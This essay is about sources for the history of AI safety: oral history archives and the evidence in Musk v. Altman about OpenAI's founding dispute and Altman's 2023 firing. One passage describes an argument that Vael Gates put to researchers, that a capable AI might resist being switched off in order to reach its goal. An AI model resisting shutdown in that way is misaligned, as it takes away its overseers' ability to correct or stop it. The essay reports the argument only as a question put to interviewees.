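Charles Weiner, who directed AIP's history centre from 1965 to 1974, thought historians should interview people much sooner. "Why wait thirty or forty years to interview someone?" he later wrote. In 1975 he moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and began recording the ongoing debate over the safety of recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. Some people feared that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and cause disease.

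In 1974 leading molecular biologists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone some of these experiments. The following February, 155 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to end the pause and draw up safety guidelines. Weiner had heard one of the organisers, David Baltimore, describe the plans at MIT. He admired the scientists' sense of responsibility but wondered how they could leave the public out.

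*Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025) reconstructs how the collection came about. Over four years, Weiner and Rae Goodell, who had written her dissertation on how scientists use the media, interviewed 122 people, including 36 who had been at Asilomar. They spoke to biologists on both sides, officials who wrote the rules, activists, local politicians and journalists. Most interviews began with the narrator's family and career, as Kuhn's team had recommended, and then turned to the risks, Asilomar and the guidelines. The narrators approved the transcripts before release. The team also gathered about 5,000 documents and taped meetings and hearings.

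Much of this concerned Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for riskier experiments, at the second-highest of four safety levels. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the city council imposed a six-month moratorium. A board of nine citizens then questioned experts for five months. In February 1977 the city adopted the first law in the United States on recombinant DNA research, which let the laboratory go ahead with extra precautions.

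Interviewing people so soon produced admissions that would probably have been harder to get later, and that council minutes would be unlikely to record. Vellucci had compared the laboratory to Frankenstein's, and newspapers as far away as London repeated the comparison. In May 1977 he told Goodell that he had made it on purpose, because reporters were never satisfied without it: "So I played Frankenstein to the high heavens." Barbara Ackermann, a councillor, told Goodell that *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a deadly microbe from space that she had recently seen on television, had added to her doubts about the laboratory.

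In 1983 Vellucci spoke at the opening of Cambridge's first biotechnology company, where he said he was not worried about the research as long as it paid taxes. The feared accident had not happened, and the experiments on hindsight suggest he might by then have remembered being less alarmed, or less cynical, in 1976 than he was. The 1977 recording was made too early to be affected by that hindsight, though he may have wanted to look clever in it.

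Weiner also checked the stenographers' transcript of a hearing against his own videotape and found the transcript full of inaccuracies. He told the Harvard biologist Ruth Hubbard, a critic of the laboratory, that this was partly why he was asking her about the hearing. He went through with her, step by step, who had known about the laboratory plans and when. An interviewer might reconstruct the week before a model release in the same way, which is much easier two years afterwards than thirty.

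### An absence from Asilomar

Interviews and letters can also explain different parts of the same event. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) looks at the immunologist Niels Jerne, who agreed to join the Asilomar organising committee but did not take part. Later books variously say that he could not accept the invitation, that he resigned from the committee, or that the organisers dropped him.

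In a letter written just over two weeks after the conference, Jerne explained that he had been in bed with a fever and had not wanted anyone to know. Sydney Brenner, a fellow organiser, repeated within three months that Jerne had been ill. But in a March 1976 interview John Tooze, a senior official of the European organisation whose council Jerne chaired, said Jerne had telephoned with a complicated set of reasons. Tooze said Jerne might have had a meeting in Japan and also "thought the whole damn thing was wrong".

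Cobb suspects that the illness was at least partly diplomatic. Jerne wrote the letter himself, close to the events, but he had a reason to be polite to the man who had invited him. Tooze had less reason to be polite, but he was vague about the details and was recalling a telephone call from a year earlier. Only the letter could establish what Jerne told the organisers, but the suggestion that he objected to the whole exercise comes from the interview alone. A historian of a frontier lab will face the same problem when a researcher's resignation message mentions family reasons and a colleague remembers a quarrel.

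Cobb also shows what a collection can miss if it starts from the people who attended. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had campaigned successfully against biological weapons, was not at Asilomar. Baltimore told the participants at the start that the meeting would not deal with such weapons. One working group still wanted the final statement to call for an international ban on building altered microbes for military use. Paul Berg, who led the organisers, replaced this with a sentence saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available. The historian Susan Wright followed the exchange on tapes of the final session, which are better evidence of who changed the wording than anyone's memory.

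The Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to apply recombinant DNA to weapons. Weiner's narrators could describe their fears, but probably none of them knew about the programme. Even early interviews can't record information that narrators were never given.

### How an archive can mislead

By 1979 more than 80 people had used the MIT collection. It became a main source for the standard histories, including Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* and Wright's *Molecular Politics*. Weiner's own book on scientists' social responsibility remained unfinished, and the documentary history he planned with Goodell never appeared. The interviews reached readers through other people's books, which is a good argument for depositing interviews instead of keeping them for one's own.

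Leber argues that the collection also created a myth. Weiner wanted to disprove the idea that science is neutral and value-free, and Cambridge suited that purpose. In later histories, Asilomar came to stand for scientists settling matters among themselves, and Cambridge for democratic control of research. Leber considers both pictures exaggerated. Cambridge had set up citizens' committees before. Many of the speakers at the hearings were biologists who had already been arguing inside Harvard, and the university was by then close to approving the rooms. The opponents were loosely connected, and some disliked Vellucci's rhetoric.

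Weiner's part in the interviews is one cause. While asking Tooze a question, he said that safety was only the immediate issue and that the larger one concerned culture and politics, so Tooze knew what his interviewer thought. Weiner also edited the first hearing, which reportedly lasted from seven in the evening until midnight, into a half-hour teaching film that centres on Vellucci's clashes with the scientists.

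But the interviews also contain evidence against the myth. George Wald, a Harvard Nobel laureate who opposed the laboratory, told Weiner it was odd that people saw the dispute as left against right, since some of the biologists who wanted to go ahead considered themselves on the left. Goodell, who had done some of the interviews, wrote in 1979 that the Cambridge story was already taking on mythical dimensions. The bias seems to have come at least as much from what later writers selected as from what the narrators said. Anyone who reads the full transcripts can correct for that, which isn't possible with a book whose interview notes stay private.

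Krimsky had sat on the citizens' board, and Weiner's team interviewed him. He then wrote *Genetic Alchemy*, a history that relied on the MIT interviews. Reviewers accused him of bias. A reader who finds the same judgement about the board in the book and the interviews may be looking at one person's view twice. This could also happen in AI safety, a small field where many of the people likely to write its history have worked at the labs, advised them or campaigned against them.

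Putting only part of a collection online can narrow the picture further. MIT Libraries' digital platform offers eight items from its *oral history collection on the recombinant DNA controversy*. Five are Cambridge records such as hearings and correspondence, and three are sets of photographs connected with Asilomar. None is an interview, so a student who relies on the platform will see the emphasis on Cambridge and miss the interviewees who complicate it.

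The obvious AI equivalent of Cambridge is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. It was public and dramatic, so historians will want to cover it. But a project that devoted most of its interviews to that week would make it look like the centre of the field's safety debate, whether or not it was.

Later biology archives have mostly gone back to life stories. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Oral History Collection* contains interviews with 200 life scientists, recorded between 1990 and 2024. In 1997 Sally Smith Hughes interviewed Paul Berg for the Bancroft Library at the University of California, Berkeley. By then he had won a Nobel Prize and seen recombinant DNA become an industry. Weiner's team had interviewed him during the dispute over the technique, so a historian can compare what Berg said in the 1970s with what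 he remembered some twenty years later. Few archives allow this comparison, but it would be easy to arrange for AI, because the interviewer would need only to record someone soon after a decision and get consent for a later interview.

Regulators should be interviewed too. North Carolina State University's *Archiving Agricultural Genetic Engineering and Society (AAGES) Oral Histories 2012-2018* includes interviews with regulators, scientists and scholars chosen for their differing views of genetic engineering.

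### Computing archives

The largest of the computing programmes discussed here is probably that of the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. It has over a thousand interviews and demonstrations, according to the museum's *Oral Histories* page. Anyone can suggest a narrator. The museum also collects first-hand written accounts, which are made without an interviewer to question the writer. In January 2026 it opened a digital portal, OpenCHM, where users can search its oral histories together with documents, images and software (Computer History Museum, 2026). The portal also has an interface for programmers.

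Most of the interviews follow a whole career. The museum's AI narrators include John McCarthy, who helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name, and Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, a way of reasoning with probabilities. Both spent most of their careers in universities. Their interviews move from education to research, which suits the history of an idea better than that of a company's decision.

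The Computer History Museum's interview with Ray Ozzie, who succeeded Bill Gates as Microsoft's chief software architect, comes closer to documenting a company's decision. According to the museum's summary, Ozzie pushed Microsoft towards online services, but the company moved slowly because so much of its revenue came from Office on personal computers. He left in 2010, and the interview took place at least five years later, since he also discusses a company he founded after December 2015. It gives one participant's account of a strategic dispute, and his side later won. A historian would also want interviews with the people who defended the Office business.

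Other programmes choose their narrators differently. The Association for Computing Machinery, computing's main professional society, interviews winners of its Turing Award, so it reaches people only after the profession has judged their work a success. Archives of IT records people from the British technology industry. The Charles Babbage Institute at the University of Minnesota has tied many interviews to research projects. For one project in the late 1980s and early 1990s, its historians interviewed former managers of the Pentagon office that funded much early AI research, as well as scientists who had received its funding. Of these programmes, this project is the closest model for a study of AI decisions, because the historians started with an institution and its choices and then looked for the people who had made them.

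The University of Edinburgh, an early centre of AI research, recorded seven interviews in 2024. The narrators include Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate there and later became one of the main developers of neural networks. According to the university's *Oral Histories* page, each narrator received an information sheet and signed a consent form before the interview, then checked and corrected the transcript, and the university published the approved version. It also published the audio for six of the seven interviews, so listeners can check whether any correction to those transcripts fixed an error, such as a misheard name, or softened a criticism.

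The same page links to a recording of a 1973 BBC debate in which the mathematician James Lighthill argued with McCarthy, Donald Michie of Edinburgh and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked at Edinburgh until 1970. Lighthill had written a critical report on AI research for a British funding body. The recording preserves what each side was willing to say before either knew how the field would develop, though it is not oral history.

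### Frontier labs in the archives

It is hard to tell from their summaries how well these archives cover frontier labs, because the summaries describe careers in a paragraph or two and can easily leave out a single job or decision. A researcher would have to search the transcripts to count the narrators who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenCHM's programming interface might make that practical for the largest collection.

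Counting narrators by employer would overstate how well the archives cover company decisions. Hinton would be counted because he worked at Google from 2013 to 2023, mostly in one of the two groups that the company merged into Google DeepMind. But Edinburgh presumably interviewed him because of his time there in the 1970s, and the recording is probably more useful as a source on that period than on Google's decisions. A stricter count would include only narrators who were at the company when it made a particular decision and whose interviewers asked about it.

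Few interviews are likely to pass, because archives tend to approach people late in their careers and OpenAI dates only from 2015. Most of its early staff are still working, often for a competitor. Interviewing them now would mean following Weiner rather than Kuhn, but Weiner's scientists worked mainly at universities and could talk about their employers fairly freely. The Computer History Museum's *Artificial Intelligence at CHM* lists the questions its staff ask of a possible acquisition, including whether it represents a key change or an instructive failure, and whether it comes from someone others have overlooked. A release that a lab cancelled after its own tests would count as an instructive failure, and the tester who argued for cancelling it might be someone others have overlooked.

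### Interviews with AI researchers

People in the AI safety field have also recorded interviews, for other purposes. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers, and that May published a first set of 11 transcripts without names. Gates chose nearly all of the 97 from researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. Gates asked them what they expected from AI, then presented two arguments. The first was that it will be hard to make a very capable system do exactly what its designers want, and the second was that such a system might resist being switched off because it could not reach its goal once it was off.

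These transcripts are valuable because Gates recorded them months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when many researchers had never had to form a public opinion on the subject. If researchers were asked today what they thought of such risks in 2022, the hindsight effects that Fischhoff and Beyth measured could distort their answers. The transcripts avoid this problem, and they include people who found the arguments unconvincing or had not thought about them, who rarely appear in histories of a movement.

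Gates's interviews are weaker evidence of what the whole profession believed. Researchers who agreed to talk to a stranger about the future of AI may have been more interested in it than those who did not reply. Gates also supplied the arguments, so the answers show how people reacted to one version of the case, not what they would have raised themselves. Weiner's question to Tooze had the same weakness, though it is easier to see in Gates's interviews, where the argument and the reply appear side by side.

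Anonymity limits the interviews more, though it probably made the researchers more candid, particularly those who worked for companies. A historian outside the project can't go back to an unnamed narrator, compare the interview with what that person later did (such as running a safety team), or find out whether two similar answers came from colleagues in the same office.

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 people working on AI safety or its governance, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He asked how human-level AI might arrive and go wrong, what the safety movement should try to achieve, and what mistakes it had made. He published the results as a series of LessWrong posts, with names and dates, so a historian can later check whether, for example, an Anthropic researcher's view in early 2024 matched the company's policy or the researcher's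 own later statements.

These 17 people were not a sample of a larger group. Many people in their community know one another and read the same forums, so agreement among the 17 is weak evidence that they reached a view independently. Weiner, by contrast, interviewed both the biologists who wanted the laboratory and those who opposed it. McLean also sorted the answers by theme, which makes the series easy to read but separates each remark from the question and conversation that led to it.

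Gates and McLean both asked about opinions and forecasts, which researchers can discuss without revealing anything confidential. Neither set out to ask who had approved a release or overruled an objection, and a frontier lab employee speaking under their own name would have had strong reasons not to answer. An archive could have offered a compromise between the two approaches by publishing the transcript anonymously at first and releasing the name after an agreed number of years.

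## Court testimony and internal documents from OpenAI

Lawyers have asked staff of a frontier lab who approved a decision and who objected to it, which archivists have rarely done. In 2024 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival lab xAI, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. He accused them of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. In *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI had to hand over emails and private notes, and people who had run the company had to answer questions under oath. Historians can now study in some detail the founders' fight over control in 2017 and the board's firing of Altman in November 2023.

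### A verdict about dates

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors rejected Musk's claims on 18 May. They found only that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit purpose (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was advisory, which left the decision to the judge. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the jury took less than two hours and that the judge agreed with its verdict and dismissed the case.

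According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors never reached the question of whether Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had aided the alleged breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

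The court therefore left the history unsettled. Two weeks into the trial, the judge said that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). But the jurors only had to decide whom they believed about timing. Their finding implies that Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue by about August 2021, three years before he filed.

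One email exchange shows why they might have thought so. OpenAI (2025) said in a motion that in March 2019 Altman had sent Musk a draft press release about a new for-profit subsidiary. Musk replied by asking Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in it.

The filings are on the court's docket under case number 4:24-cv-04722-YGR, and historians should cite them from there. Copies of the best-known deposition circulating online have gaps of more than a hundred pages.

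### The founders' fight over control

The two sides agree on the outline. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, announcing that donors had committed $1 billion. OpenAI reports receiving about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020. In 2017 the founders discussed raising more through a public benefit corporation (B-corp), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, but could not agree on who would control it. Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary a year later.

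The two sides dispute whether Brockman and the others misled Musk about their intentions. Much of the evidence is in notes that Brockman typed for himself in 2017. Musk's lawyers obtained them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents, and quoted short extracts in a filing. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer passages beside the extracts. The three pairs show how leaving out a few lines can change the way an extract reads.

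Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted in 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes of a call that September, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor", in the form of a B-corp or an ordinary company. He ends by saying that he will start the process the next day. So the phrase described the new company he wanted, not a pure non-profit.

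OpenAI overstated its case when it said Musk had agreed to the exact structure the company has now. He said only that the non-profit should still exist "in some form", and did not say how much it should own or control. He also said it was vital not to lose the moral high ground.

The second extract, from 6 November 2017, is Brockman's conclusion that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". Musk's lawyers called this a secret plan, but the longer passage makes it look more like a preference that was still changing. Sutskever had just said that his views were not set in stone and that he could be happy with a non-profit, and Brockman then wrote that it was unclear how they would get to a B-corp. OpenAI says in its 2026 commentary that Musk and his key staff knew of the preference, but a historian would want a message from 2017 to support that claim.

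The third extract did Brockman the most harm. He wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Read alone, this looks like a plan to deceive, but OpenAI says "commit" referred to a request Musk had made a month earlier. He had asked them to give him two more board seats, promise not to quit for a period and agree not to recruit each other's people. If so, Brockman was explaining why they should not accept terms they might later break, and OpenAI says they never accepted them.

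Other lines in the same entry are harder to explain away. Brockman predicted that if they converted the non-profit after a nasty fight, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit. Musk's lawyers cut the last words of the sentence, "just without him", which suggest that Brockman worried about hiding a for-profit that excluded Musk. OpenAI printed those words and another line missing from Musk's extract, "the true answer is that we want him out."

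The passages from Brockman's diary in OpenAI's post also have cuts, marked with ellipses. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* reported lines that do not appear in the post. In one, Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". In another, he considered what would take him to $1 billion. Each side chose extracts that helped its case, and the two sets together still don't make up the whole diary. Historians need the complete exhibit, including the days when Brockman wrote nothing about Musk, to judge how often he thought about money or about the mission.

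Brockman explained some of the entries at the trial. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered it for The Verge, he testified that he, Altman and Sutskever had discussed removing Musk from the board. He and Sutskever decided against it because, although it felt right for the mission, it felt wrong personally. Lopatto linked that decision to the entry in which Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk. The notes fit this reading, since the next phrase is about converting to a B-corp without him. But Brockman's testimony isn't independent support for it, because by then he had every reason to have studied his notes closely.

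The evidence of what Musk believed at the time comes partly from a go-between, Shivon Zilis. In January 2026 the judge refused to end the case without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that she cited a September 2017 email in which Zilis told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the non-profit structure. She considered it alongside a note about a lie that Brockman wrote two months later. She ruled that a jury could reasonably find for Musk, but did not decide whether Brockman had lied.

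According to OpenAI, Zilis also carried messages the other way, telling Brockman and Sutskever what Musk wanted them to commit to. She later joined OpenAI's board and, according to Musk's lawyer, had "at times a romantic relationship" with Musk. If she softened or misheard something in either direction, both men could be honestly describing what they had been led to believe.

Companies' summaries can also depart from the original documents. Musk wrote to the others on 31 January 2018 that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". In an earlier timeline, OpenAI paraphrased him as predicting certain failure unless it merged into Tesla, his car company. He was pressing for a merger, so the paraphrase may combine two things he said, but a historian who quoted the timeline would attribute to the email a condition that was not in it as quoted at the trial.

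The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, judged that Altman's version of the falling-out with Musk fits the evidence better than Musk's, although he doubts Altman's candour on other matters. Based on the fuller notes, thezvi seems about right on whether Musk opposed a for-profit, which Musk plainly did not in September 2017. It is less clear that he is right on whether Brockman and Sutskever told Musk everything that autumn.

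### Five accounts of the firing

The accounts of Altman's firing came out over two and a half years. The first was the board's announcement on 17 November 2023. The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that they had lost confidence in his leadership. They gave no example, so the announcement establishes the date and the directors' public reason, but not what he was supposed to have concealed. Three days later Sutskever, one of those directors, publicly regretted his part in the decision, and by the fifth day Altman was returning.

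Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not made removal necessary. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side.

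WilmerHale's interviews are probably the best existing evidence about the firing. The lawyers finished them within four months, before most of the forgetting that memory experiments would predict, and spoke to many more people than have testified since. But OpenAI released only the conclusions, and lawyers' interview notes are normally privileged, so a court cannot easily compel the firm to disclose them.

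Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, gave the first detailed account from the board's side in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she published a paper he disliked. According to Toner, two executives told the board in October 2023 about their own bad experiences with him and supplied screenshots.

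Toner and WilmerHale could both be right about safety, though their accounts seem to conflict. A director can believe that a product is safe enough to sell and still dismiss a chief executive for misdescribing the checks on it. The summary's wording excludes concern about the product, while Toner's complaint was about honesty. Neither account makes clear whether any particular release worried her in November 2023, so a future interviewer could ask her.

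In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He thought Altman should be fired, and had been considering it for at least a year, waiting until a majority of the directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

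Sutskever's account of how the memo began differs a little from Toner's. Toner said the executives came forward. Sutskever said that, after some discussions, the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, then said it might have come from all three. Both accounts can be true if he raised the complaints in conversation and the directors then asked for proof. Who acted first matters because directors already looking for grounds to dismiss someone will read a memo differently from directors who are surprised by it.

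His testimony complicates hers on two other points. He and Altman had discussed asking Toner to leave the board, and he had at one point supported the idea because he thought her article criticising OpenAI and praising its competitor Anthropic was close to obviously inappropriate. So Altman did not invent all the opposition to her, whatever he told the other directors. Toner also defended the secrecy of the firing as the only way to stop Altman from undermining it, but Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

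The 2026 trial was less useful on the firing than its length might suggest, because the judge limited what jurors could hear about it. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing but not that a prominent firm had investigated it independently. The order also excluded the press release on the investigation's results and a social media post by Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who became interim chief executive when the board fired Altman.

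The judge let Musk's side use passages of Toner's deposition about an article she and McCauley had written for The Economist in May 2024, because Toner could properly answer questions about her own words. The judge excluded passages in which McCauley's questioners read her parts of a Wall Street Journal article about the firing, because nobody who wrote it would testify.

### Who approached Anthropic

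Witnesses disagree most sharply about the weekend after the firing, when the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, and that he then joined a second call with Anthropic's leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. He said he was very unhappy about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he could not name, and the talks ended quickly.

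Sutskever's testimony about who began the talks is weak, and Toner disputes it. He first said he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached Toner, then said in the next sentence that "they reached out" with a proposal to merge and take over OpenAI's leadership. He learned of the approach from Toner's report to the board, so he witnessed the two calls but not whatever came before them. News reports in November 2023 said the board approached Anthropic, but they relied on unnamed sources.

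A historian can reasonably accept that the calls took place, since Sutskever took part in them, and that he opposed a merger. His ranking of the other directors' enthusiasm is one participant's impression, formed while he was angry about the idea. The origin of the talks is best left open until someone produces a message or a phone record from that weekend. Anthropic's staff would be as likely as Toner to have one, but Anthropic was not a party to the lawsuit.

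The order of the questions also matters. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, had just asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, about Daniela Amodei's marriage to a former head of that foundation, and about Toner's article praising Anthropic. This helped OpenAI suggest that a director sympathetic to a rival had been behind the firing. Sutskever appears to have answered honestly, but Eddy chose which connections he talked about. She had less reason to ask whether the directors had considered any other rescuer.

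### The common source of the memo

Eddy also asked Sutskever where the contents of his memo came from. Sutskever had already said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he kept giving the same answer as Eddy took him through the memo section by section.

One claim in the memo was that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman, so Sutskever could have asked a firsthand witness who would have contradicted the claim.

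Another section accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive and lawyer, thought about the Deployment Safety Board. The board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, reviewed models before release, and the accusation concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the board or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said.

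He had also not spoken to several other people whom the memo named as witnesses. Asked why not, he said that it had not occurred to him because he fully believed Murati. He said he had since learned no facts that changed his view, but his opinion of secondhand knowledge had changed, and he now called it "an invitation for further investigation". He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they had.

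Agreement among witnesses is weaker evidence when they share a source. Suppose three witnesses give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether Altman told Murati that a model could skip a review. Each is right 70% of the time, and the historian initially considers yes and no equally likely. If the witnesses are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 0.343, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3³, or 0.027. Given that they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. If all three are repeating one person, the probability is only 70%.

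| Witnesses who give the same answer | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| One | 70% |
| Two, independent | 84% |
| Three, independent | 93% |
| Three, all repeating one person | 70% |
| Three, with an even chance that all are repeating one person | 76% |

The figure in the last row is lower than most people would guess. Three independent witnesses of this quality agree only 37% of the time, while three people who repeat the same source always agree. Agreement is therefore evidence of a common source, and it raises the probability that there is one from 50% to about 73%.

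The calculation assumes that witnesses are as likely to be right when the true answer is no as when it is yes. It also assumes that independent witnesses make their mistakes separately, which is doubtful for colleagues who have discussed the matter, and that people who repeat a story neither add to it nor garble it. If each retelling has a one in ten chance of reversing the claim, a claim that starts out 70% reliable falls to about 63% after two retellings.

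The starting odds also matter. If a historian first thinks an accusation is 10% likely and each source is right 70% of the time, three independent witnesses raise the probability to about 59%, while three people repeating one source raise it to about 21%. Nobody can measure how often a given executive is right, so these figures are useful for comparing situations but not for estimating how likely a real claim is to be true.

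Some of the memo's evidence does not depend on Murati's word. A screenshot of a text message records what Altman typed at the time, however well she remembers it. But she chose which messages to pass on, and a reader of the memo can't see the ones she left out. Sutskever also testified from direct experience that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

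The independent directors also had sources of their own. Toner's complaints about the ChatGPT launch and the startup fund concern what Altman failed to tell the board, so she and her colleagues could speak about them from direct experience. She also relayed grievances from two executives. If these were Sutskever and Murati, as journalists have reported, the board heard some of the same incidents twice, once from Murati and once from Sutskever, who had heard about them from her. At least three people have some direct experience bearing on the broad charge that Altman told people different things, but many of the specific incidents in the memo may have only one direct witness.

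### What oath and cross-examination add

A friendly interviewer might well have accepted the memo as Sutskever's own testimony. Eddy represented the company that Altman runs, so she had a strong motive to look for weaknesses in it, and she could question Sutskever page by page with the document in front of him. She asked "Why not?" more times than most oral historians would, and her questions brought out an important fact about the memo, which is how little of it he had checked.

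Eddy also asked him about Keach Hagey's reporting for The Wall Street Journal. He confirmed that he had been waiting for the board's balance to change, but denied that he had expected employees to cheer Altman's removal. He said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Someone who had read only the article could not have known which of the two claims was accurate.

The court's power to compel disclosure was at least as valuable as the oath. Brockman would probably not have given an archive a diary in which he called a possible course of action "morally bankrupt". Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, but it survived and became Exhibit 19. The exhibits listed in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) also include emails going back to the company's first days in 2015, written before anyone involved had a lawsuit to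 win.

Witnesses can be self-interested even under oath. Sutskever testified that he still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and that he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He also admitted that he had relied on secondhand reports, and people are usually more believable when they admit something embarrassing. But this admission helped OpenAI, and so perhaps the value of his shares. That is not evidence that he shaded his answers, but his candour about the memo adds somewhat less to his credibility than it would if he had nothing to gain by it.

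### What lawyers and judges leave out

After Sutskever described the conflicting things Altman had told him and Pachocki, Eddy asked whether he had perceived that as lying. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected that the questions were bordering on harassment, and after an argument Eddy moved on to another page. An oral historian would have asked more about this incident, one of the few that Sutskever had experienced himself. It takes up a single sentence of the public testimony, while claims he got from Murati fill several pages.

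Agnolucci also instructed Sutskever not to say what his shares were worth. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he would refuse to answer, Sutskever said he had to obey his attorney. Agnolucci repeatedly objected that the board's process was irrelevant, and reminded everyone that she would make Sutskever available for only seven hours. Near the end, the court reporter said she could not take down the record because the lawyers were talking over each other.

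Relevance rules shaped the trial more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the judge made clear early on that she did not want the trial to become a debate over AI's dangers. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* she let Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testify that AI carries substantial risks and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway. She excluded his opinion that unaddressed risks could become catastrophic because it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction, which he did not adopt as his own.

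She also excluded a series of posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. The date matches that of the posts in which Jan Leike, who had co-led the company's research on controlling more capable AI, said that safety had lost out to products. The excluded posts were hearsay and did not bear on whether Musk had sued in time. Leike's posts are an excellent source for historians of safety disputes because he wrote them under his own name in the week he left.

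The judge also limited testimony about government decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and neither objected to it. The judge allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that they had negotiated with the two offices, but not to describe the negotiations or the outcome. She reasoned that nobody from either office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have cross-examined the other party to the talks. A historian who has only OpenAI's version of the negotiations faces a similar problem, but can interview the officials.

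Sealing removes parts of documents that the court did consider. OpenAI's 2025 motion covered 2017 in two pages, and the company blacked out most of the paragraphs about the negotiations with Musk. In the text that remains, OpenAI states that it needed more capital than donations could provide and, after a long gap, that it did not combine with Tesla. Elsewhere its lawyers wrote that Musk, under oath, "offered no facts, only evasion", but blacked out the passage cited as support. The judge was less willing than the parties to keep material secret. When Musk asked to seal papers about his private life, she let him redact a single sentence.

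Lawyers also decide which documents become public. Under the same court's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), the parties could use only exhibits on their agreed lists, and each side listed what might help it win. According to the court's notice, *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), the public could listen to live audio of the trial only from 4 May, after testimony had begun. For the first days, a historian will need the official transcript or the notes of reporters who were in the room.

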